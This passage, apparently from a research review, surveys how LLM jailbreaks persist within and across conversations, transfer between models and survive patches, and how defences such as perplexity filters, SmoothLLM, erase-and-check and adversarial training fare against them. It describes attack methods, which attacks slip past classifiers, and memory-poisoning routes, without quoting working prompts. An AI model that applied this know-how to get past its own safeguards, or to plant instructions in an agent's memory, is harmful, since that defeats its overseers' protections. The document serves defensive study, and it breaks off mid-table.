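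The model also gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. The first question wasn't a harmful request, and the role stayed in the system prompt for the second, so this experiment shows the effect of a standing instruction more than that of earlier compliance.

Salmani and Lewis simulated users who pursued a harmful request over long conversations. They suggest that models may also tend to accommodate positions the user has taken, so earlier concessions would make later ones more likely. They add that their experiments don't separate this tendency from other causes.

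### Suffixes that take over attention

Optimised suffixes appear to work mainly at the end of a single prompt. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The heads that normally contributed most to refusal shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix.

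In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG, an automated suffix search, to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. They traced the suffixes' effect to the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. When they blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed attack succeed. Suffixes that worked on more instructions had a stronger influence on the formatting tokens.

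At the next turn, a harmful answer, a plain question and a new set of formatting tokens separate the suffix from the reply. The model can still attend to the suffix, but the search optimized it for a position just before the reply. This could explain why GCG attacks seemed to produce a smaller persistence lift than AutoDAN, whose prompts contain general instructions. Neither Arditi's group nor Ben-Tov's measured a second turn, so this remains a guess.

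### A two-mode illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how each compliant answer could make the next one more likely. Suppose a language model is in either a refusing mode or a complying mode, and it has a 2% chance of starting in the complying mode. Each compliant answer multiplies the odds of the complying mode by 10, where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p).

| Compliant answers so far | Odds of the complying mode | Chance of the complying mode |
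|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0204 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.204 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 67% |
| 3 | 20.4 | 95% |

If a compliant answer is ten times as likely in the complying mode as in the refusing mode, then by Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds that the assistant is in the complying mode by ten. The mode doesn't have to be a physical switch. A language model learns from documents in which speakers are mostly consistent, so an assistant's answer to one forbidden question is evidence that its next answer will also comply.

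Zhang, Mistry and colleagues developed a more general version, in which each harmful example adds to the log odds and each benign example subtracts from them. As evidence for two modes, they grouped the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that two groups fitted better than one, three or four. However, refusals and harmful answers are such different texts that their activations might well form two groups even if the model had no lasting mode.

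Their success rates imply a factor much smaller than ten. GPT-5.4's rates of 10.8% with no examples and 46.9% with twelve correspond to odds of 0.12 and 0.88. Twelve examples multiplied the odds by about 7, or a factor of 1.18 per example. This calculation assumes that the model always gives a harmful answer in the complying mode and never does in the refusing mode. If it gave a harmful answer only 60% of the time in the complying mode, the factor would still be only about 1.26.

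A real jailbreak can affect later compliance more than one supplied example does. Rough estimates from Yang and colleagues' experiments put the effect of one successful GCG attack at a factor of about 18 for Llama 2 7B, but about 1 for Vicuna 7B. Those transcripts contained the attack as well as the answer, so the attack may account for most of the factor of 18.

In the toy model, the language model cannot recover while it keeps complying. If it had a 20% chance of returning to its starting point before each question, the chance that it would be in the complying mode at the next question would be about 14% after one compliant answer, 50% after two and 73% after three. That chance would level off at about 78%.

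The toy model also doesn't account for the subject of the question. A compliant answer might multiply the odds of compliance by 10 for related questions but only by 2 for unrelated ones. Three answers would then raise the chance of compliance to 95% for a related question and 14% for an unrelated one. The jailbreak would be very persistent for an attacker who wanted more detail on one subject but nearly useless for one with a list of different subjects.

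### Which predictions have researchers tested?

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after a jailbreak. The table shows the most natural prediction from each for a plainly worded follow-up question.

| Explanation | Related or unrelated questions | Deleting the harmful answer | A refusal in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of earlier answers | Both become easier, related ones probably more so | Reduces compliance | Reduces compliance |
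| General instructions still in the transcript | Both become easier | Has little effect | May have little effect |
| Shallow alignment alone | Neither becomes easier | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| The subject now looks harmless | Mainly related ones become easier | Reduces compliance if the answer helped | Reduces compliance |
| Persona drift | Both become easier until the persona returns | Has little effect if the role remains | May bring the persona back |
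| Suffix that takes over attention | Neither becomes much easier | Has little effect | Has little effect |

Researchers have partly tested whether a jailbreak affects related and unrelated questions differently. Yang and colleagues found more compliance with related follow-ups, but they didn't use matched controls. Many-shot attacks can work across subjects, which suggests that imitation alone can spread compliance beyond the original topic. A fair test would follow the same jailbreak with related and unrelated questions that the model refuses equally often when asked in a new conversation.

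The best evidence on refusals comes from Chen and colleagues' many-shot tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no refusal in the context. Adding one refused harmful request lowered the success rate to 58.0% when it was placed at the start of the context and to 42.5% when it was placed in the middle of the harmful examples. This cut the odds of success by about a fifth at the start and by more than half in the middle.

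The simple two-mode model can't explain this difference, because it gives a refusal the same weight wherever it appears. Recent text seems to count for more. When Chen and colleagues put the refusal after the final question, immediately before the reply, the success rate fell to 4.2%. However, a refusal there no longer comes between two requests.

Benign examples also weaken the effect of harmful ones. In Zhang, Mistry and colleagues' conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 28.8% with two harmful text examples alone and 24.6% with two harmful examples among six benign ones. With four harmful examples, adding four benign ones lowered the rate from 38.2% to 33.6%. These results favour imitation over shallow alignment alone, which would not explain why earlier exchanges matter. Li and colleagues' finding that inserted refusals reduce compliance also supports imitation.

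The most direct test of whether earlier compliance causes later compliance would be to delete the harmful answer, but nobody seems to have done this after a successful jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest when they blocked the influence of earlier replies, but those replies came before the jailbreak, and the outcome they measured was a classifier's label. A better experiment would keep the attacker's message, replace the harmful answer with a harmless reply of similar length, and then ask the follow-up question. The attacker's message would be responsible if the model still complied as often, and the harmful answer would be responsible if compliance fell to the level of a new conversation. Researchers could run this experiment through any API that accepts an edited transcript.

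## Can the same jailbreak be reused in new conversations?

A new conversation starts without the old transcript, but an attacker who kept a copy of the jailbreak can reuse it by sending it again.

A jailbreak may last for the rest of a conversation and still be hard to repeat in a new one. Someone may persuade a model to comply over a long exchange, choosing each message to suit the previous reply. Because the model samples its replies, it may answer the same opening message differently next time, and then the later messages will no longer fit. An API that accepts the whole old transcript avoids this problem.

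A jailbreak that worked once may fail later because the attacker asks a different question, uses a different app or account, or tries a different model. It may also fail because the provider has since changed something. An attack can still work after one of these changes but fail after another.

### New questions

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can find a universal jailbreak for the leading hosted models. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500.

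The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the group first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 other requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on three quarters of the 72 requests in at least one domain. These were the results for June and July 2026:

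| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. In the cyber domain alone, the cost for Grok fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by FAR.AI, the non-profit that ran the tests. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

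On Grok, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, 2% of the random combinations were, compared with 46% of the expert's. The expert mostly used a small set of techniques that had worked before. Someone with that experience would hardly need to search on these two models.

A combination needed to work in only one domain to count as a universal jailbreak, so the term overstates how broadly some of them apply. Most of the combinations from the random search worked in only one domain, while the expert's more often worked in three or more. An attacker with a universal jailbreak for cyber requests may still need another one for explosives.

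### What "none found" means

A search can miss jailbreaks that exist. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, there would be 300,000 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The $14,000 figure is also a statistical lower bound that depends on how much the group searched. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised it.

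Errors by the automated judges may also have kept some jailbreaks out of the count. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates were the same for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score 69% and miss the threshold. In biology the judges missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. The error rates must have varied somewhat, since ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the counts are probably still too low, especially for biology.

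Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they consider more powerful against well-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a string of text that gets harmful requests past a provider's filter. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran it against the filter Anthropic used on three of its models. A single search produced 135 strings. With one of these strings attached, 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests got past the filter. This rate includes any requests that the model itself then refused.

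People can also find jailbreaks that a fixed set of attacks misses. The Decoder reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for the same model. The updates may have fixed the problem, or FAR.AI may not have tried the combination that the institute's jailbreak used.

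Finding universal jailbreaks has become harder for some models. The AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher there, said the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months, though the institute broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

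There is less public evidence about the newest models:

- OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.
- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse with GPT-6.2 Astra. With Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological misuse.
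- Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute did publish tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, but the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the model with its cyber safeguards switched off.

Gray Swan's percentages don't show how many jailbreaks are universal. A rate of 6% could mean that six attacks in a hundred work on every request, or that every attack works on 6% of requests. Only the six attacks in the first case would be worth sharing.

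### Another app or account

Two restaurants might run chatbots on the same model with different system prompts. A jailbreak that works on one chatbot won't necessarily work on the other.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, built attacks against seven open models that had no special system prompt. They then sent exactly the same attacks to each model with one of five system prompts that gave it a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of these prompts mentioned safety, and the models refused every harmful request when there was no attack.

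Changing the system prompt raised the success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58% in one case and lowered the rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2% in another. No personality was consistently safer. The conscientious one raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points and that of another by four, and it didn't change a third. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online. With these, a success rate that had been 14% ranged from 4% to 64%.

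In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than no special prompt. That is close to chance, since a personality would come out highest in 17 or 18 pairs if all six conditions were equally likely to do so. Still, Park and colleagues had built the attacks for the condition without a personality, so one might have expected them to work best there.

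These are small, fairly old models, and the largest changes come from picking extremes out of many comparisons. Given these results, it is still risky to assume that a jailbreak developed in one app will work in another, or for a company to assume that its chatbot is safe because the underlying model did well in someone else's test.

Whether a jailbreak can be reused can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A prompt that works for a new customer could then fail for a flagged one. Reuse across users was common in the earlier trade in jailbroken chatbots, where one stored prompt was used in thousands of conversations.

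### Transfer to other models

A jailbreak transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. The leaderboard results contain some evidence of transfer. The expert wrote one set of 500 combinations without tailoring it to any model, and 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 231 on Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 of the 500 worked on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 500 were universal jailbreaks on the Anthropic or OpenAI models.

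In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict whether jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sent each prompt ten times to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies, and counted the prompt as a success if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

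To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the end of every prompt. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of the two models is then

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

If two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 60/140, or 43%. Models score highly if they represent the same prompts as similar, even if their activations are otherwise arranged differently. Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't directly depend on when the models refuse.

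Angell and colleagues then tested whether a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the chance that a prompt that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first model than a prompt that failed on the second. A score of 50% would mean that strength on the first model didn't predict success on the second. Every pair of highly similar models scored well, while scores for dissimilar pairs varied. Scores were more closely related to similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

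This suggests that models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks partly because they represent text in similar ways. However, the measure reflects how well transfer can be predicted, not how often it happens. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the second model, the measure could still be near 100% as long as those ten were the strongest on the first.

A correlation between similar representations and jailbreak transfer could have another cause, such as similar training data, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, while also training it on its own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. The imitator's internal representations became more like those of the other model, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the other model. This is stronger evidence that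 similarity causes transfer, although imitation changes a model's style and knowledge as well as its representations.

The result matters for hosted models because the training used only harmless answers, which an ordinary customer can collect without triggering a filter. However, the experiments used only open models without a provider's separate filters. A jailbreak that transfers to a hosted model still has to get past any filters the provider has added.

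### How long a jailbreak keeps working

Early jailbreaks could stay online for months and still work. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online in 2022 and 2023, and identified five that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days and still worked when they tested it.

A jailbreak technique may keep working long after a particular wording of it stops working. Providers now patch widely shared prompts, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to work less well and wrote a new version based on the idea behind a published attack. The security company F5 similarly found that models resisted public collections of attacks much better than new variations on them. F5 also describes a study of Qwen3Guard-8B, a model built to detect harmful prompts, in which its accuracy fell from about 91% on public tests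 to 33.8% on attacks that were new to it.

Some providers don't block a known jailbreak even when it is reused word for word. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98–100% for low-skill attackers in every domain tested.

A new version can also fix a weakness in one domain but not in others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

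Developers can patch a jailbreak quickly under enough pressure. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to abuse one. The US Commerce Department responded with an export-control order that led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone, according to F5 (2026). Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow rather than universal. CybersecAsia reported that Anthropic later brought the model back with an updated filter, which the company said blocked that exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the filter handles new variations.

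The provider usually decides when to fix a reported jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describes reporting jailbreaks to AI companies, which listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. A jailbreak may also work for longer if the attacker keeps it private instead of posting it online, because the provider then has to find it through its own logs or tests.

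### How useful are the answers?

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. A jailbreak with wide scope could still be of little use if the model answers badly. Timm and colleagues checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

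Earlier research found that jailbreaks often make answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2025 study of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many-shot attacks caused almost no loss in answer quality, while methods such as PAIR and TAP caused losses of more than 90%. These methods rewrite the question and may change it so much that the answer no longer helps.

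Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on newer models, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which require the model to decode the question first. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result.

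When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points), but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% (7.1 points) when it had the most time to reason. More capable models were better at decoding the ciphers, which explains part of the difference. Accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning and on those with longer jailbreaks. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 lost just 2%.

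These figures probably understate the loss somewhat. A real attacker has no answer key and can't know which of the ten ways of asking gave the best answer. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 74%, it loses 7.5% of its accuracy but 11% of its advantage over guessing. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% on a longer task that it carried out as an agent.

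Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so their effect on answers matters less in practice. Those that still get past them reduce the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Complex ciphers, such as one based on Fibonacci numbers, evaded the filters 52–92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded them at least as often and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a capable model less useful to an attacker.

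An attacker who reuses a cipher has to encode every question and may get a worse answer each time. If the model keeps complying after the first success, the attacker can switch to plain language, which might restore some of the lost quality, though nobody has tested this.

### Memory and stored notes

In a product with a memory feature, the first reply in a new conversation also depends on the saved notes, m:

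r₁ ~ p_θ( · | s, m, u₁)

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, may keep notes on their work. If harmful instructions get into those notes, the attacker doesn't have to send them again.

Jailbreak instructions can carry over through a system's memory only if the system saves them, retrieves them in a later conversation and then follows them. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of saving them, a 20% chance of retrieving them in any later conversation and a 30% chance of following them once retrieved. Once saved, the instructions would take effect in 6% of later conversations. If nobody deletes them, the chance that they take effect at least once in 50 conversations is 95%, or 48% after allowing for the chance that the system never saved them.

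Evidence that jailbreaks can persist through an agent's memory in practice is limited, according to a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026). They describe one such attack, MINJA, in which an attacker uses ordinary queries to get harmful text into an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves it. The attack fails if the agent doesn't retrieve the text. They count an attack of this kind as a jailbreak only if it gets past a safety rule, so a planted note that makes a shopping agent prefer one brand wouldn't count.

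An attacker using their own account gains little from storing a jailbreak in memory, because they could just paste it in again. The risk is greater if several people share an agent, because one person's instructions could affect another's session. Mia and colleagues also tested defences on agents built with two small models, and found that an agent's memory could remain unsafe even when a filter blocked the harmful reply. A provider that checks only the final answer could therefore stop an attack in one session but leave the attacker's instructions in memory for the next.

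## How well do defences against perturbations work against jailbreaks?

Several defences against jailbreaks come from earlier work on altered images. They exploit weaknesses that computed perturbations tend to have. The altered text may not resemble anything a person would write, may stop working when a few characters change, or may leave the harmful request next to it unchanged. A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may have none of these weaknesses.

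### Filtering out unnatural text

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a prompt X made up of n tokens,

log PPL(X) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it relies on the attack looking unnatural and does not measure meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so the typo raises the score far more than reversing the opinion does.

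Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested the filter on suffixes from GCG, the automated suffix search, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The filter stopped at least 99% of the attacked prompts on five small open models. It also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when the researchers scored the text in windows of ten tokens.

Checking a prompt in windows helps because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens score 3 each and the 20 tokens of a suffix score 12 each. The average for the whole prompt is 3.9, which might pass, but the average for a window inside the suffix is 12.

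The perplexity filter does little against readable attacks. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), Mai, Hong and colleagues found that it didn't reduce the success of the attacks they tested. They attributed this to how readable jailbreaks had become. In Google's tests with instructions planted in emails, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter may also reject code, web addresses and mathematics by mistake, because they can have high perplexity.

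An attacker can also search for a suffix that both jailbreaks the model and has low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues tried this, the search could not achieve both, and only 20% of the resulting attacks got past the windowed filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) later reported a more successful attack. The filter perfectly separated ordinary GCG suffixes from natural prompts, but suffixes optimised against it had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

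### Altered copies and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, rely on fragility instead. They found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence works in three steps:

1. Software makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbroken.
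3. The software takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers on the winning side.

Let α be the chance that the changes to one copy break the attack. The chance that the user gets a safe answer is then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t that gives a safe majority

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and an α of 80%, at least three copies must break the attack:

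10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94%

A fluent jailbreak may survive most changes to its wording. If α is only 10%, the same sum gives about 1%.

| Chance that one alteration breaks the attack | One copy | Five copies | Eleven copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |

Taking a majority vote across altered copies of a prompt makes the more likely outcome even more likely. This helps the defender when an attack fails on most altered copies, but when the attack works on most of them, a single altered copy would stop it more often than a vote across eleven.

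The formula assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, each with the same α. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the software draws each copy's changes separately. The formula does not hold for an α averaged over many different attacks. If 80% of attacks always break and 20% never do, the average α is 80%, but the vote stops only 80% of attacks however many copies it uses.

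In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. PAIR uses an attacker model to rewrite the request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

SmoothLLM has to run the model once for each altered copy of a prompt, and the alterations can damage ordinary users' harmless questions too. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Mai and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut attack success by an average of 13% and added 0.83 seconds per reply. It also raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 19% to 36% on harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito.

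Paraphrasing exploits the same weakness. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt before the target model read it, which usually removed the suffix. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but the quality of ordinary answers dropped by about 10%. There is less reason to expect paraphrasing to stop a role-play jailbreak, because rewording leaves the role play intact.

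### Erasing parts of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence with a guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented. To guard against adversarial suffixes of up to d tokens, erase-and-check removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d. It then uses a safety filter to label the full prompt and each shortened version harmful or safe, and rejects the prompt if any of them is labelled harmful.

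To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker sends P followed by a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so the filter flags the attacker's prompt whatever the suffix contains.

The guarantee therefore covers every harmful request that the filter recognises without an attack. It covered 92% of the harmful test requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the job. With d set to 20, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version passed 98%.

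Stronger guarantees need far more checks. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, the suffix version needs 21 checks. Covering a block of added tokens anywhere in the prompt takes about 2,000, and covering 20 tokens scattered through it would take more than 10²⁰.

All these guarantees hold only if the attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds no more than a limited number of tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, deleting tokens won't restore P. The attacker can also add more text than the limit allows, as in a long role play.

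### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while they train a model and teach it to respond correctly to them. For an image classifier, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of adversarial training finds which allowed change δ causes the largest error J, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error. The method relies on future attacks resembling the ones in training. With images, the limit ε defines the set of attacks, and one to five gradient computations are enough to find an effective one.

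Neither condition holds for jailbreaks. There is no natural ε, and GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. Jain and colleagues considered this too much computation to repeat throughout training, so they fine-tuned a small Llama model on human-written harmful requests paired with refusals. GCG still succeeded 95–96% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same token in response to almost any prompt.

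Training on a wider range of attacks has worked better, but it has limits. Circuit breakers stopped most single-message attacks, but the multi-turn Crescendo attack still succeeded more than half the time.

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to draw automated suffix searches towards 100 rare "trap" tokens. A suffix that contains these tokens may fail, and if it succeeds, the tokens make it easy to detect. In tests with five suffix attacks on three open models, 8.3% of attempts produced a harmful answer, and the trap tokens exposed 88% of those. The headline success rate of 1% includes only the undetected attacks. Someone who writes a role play by hand doesn't run a search, so they have no reason to use the trap tokens.

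Defences against perturbations are of limited use against jailbreaks, because most published jailbreaks no longer depend on individual tokens. Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks since 2023, of which 23 work by composing or rewriting the whole prompt.

### An attempt to restore a limit

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a common limit for attacks on language models, based on how often pairs of tokens occur together. They counted the pairs in a collection of one trillion tokens from books, websites, code and other sources, and estimated

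p(w₂ | w₁) = count(w₁ followed by w₂) / count(w₁)

Adding one to each token pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. An attack is allowed if the perplexity of every eight-token window stays below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. Checking a prompt takes only a table lookup, and anyone can see which token pairs caused a rejection. The limit is the same for every target model, so researchers can compare attacks on different models.

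For images, ε limits how far an attacker can move an input from the original. The threshold also restricts the attacker, but it limits how unusual the text can be, so an attacker can still replace the whole prompt with a fluent story.

Boreiko and colleagues then tested five attacks on ten open models. In their original form, GCG and a random-search attack almost always failed the check. After the group adapted them to use more common pairs of tokens, random search succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 89% with no limit, and GCG succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 28%. PAIR, whose prompts were already readable, stayed at 13%, well below both adapted attacks.

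A stricter threshold had more effect. When the filter passed only 95% of natural text, random search succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B. But a service that rejected 5% of ordinary text would annoy many of its customers, and it would reject text in some languages more often than in others. Even at the looser threshold, the filter rejected 69% of test requests in Finnish and 38% in French, compared with 0.3% in English.

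### How do the defences compare?

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models with eight added defences. The defences included a perplexity filter, erase-and-check and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for signs of a jailbreak. These are some of the average success rates:

| Attack | Form | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight |
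|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| LAA | Fixed template with a searched suffix | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | Role play shared online | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | Request rewritten by a model | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Request rewritten by a model | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Request disguised with harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

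Prompt-Guard stopped the strongest attack, LAA, completely, because every LAA prompt contains much the same template. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt in natural language each time, and both still succeeded more than 15% of the time against all eight defences together. Fluency alone doesn't protect a jailbreak, since AIM is fluent and its success rate fell to zero. Reusing one text many times therefore makes a jailbreak easier for a classifier to detect.

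LAA is the same random-search attack that did best under Boreiko and colleagues' limit. Their windowed filter stopped the original form of LAA, but the perplexity filter in Chu and colleagues' test had no effect on the attack. LAA's long, readable template may have kept the prompt's average perplexity low despite the suffix.

Erase-and-check cut the success rate of the AIM jailbreak template from 62% to 3%, although the defence's guarantee doesn't cover attacks like AIM. The safety filter probably classified the template as harmful. The success rate of DrAttack, which rewords the request, fell only from 63% to 58%.

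The remaining 16–36% may overstate the danger. The nine models answered 42% of the test questions without a jailbreak, including most of those about political campaigning and impersonation. Some of the answers that got through may be ones that neither the models nor the filters classify as harmful.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for the best combination of 15 defences. They chose five representative attacks from 19 and gave similar attacks the same number of queries. They measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality of ordinary answers on three other models.

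| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Loss of quality in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | 8.9% |
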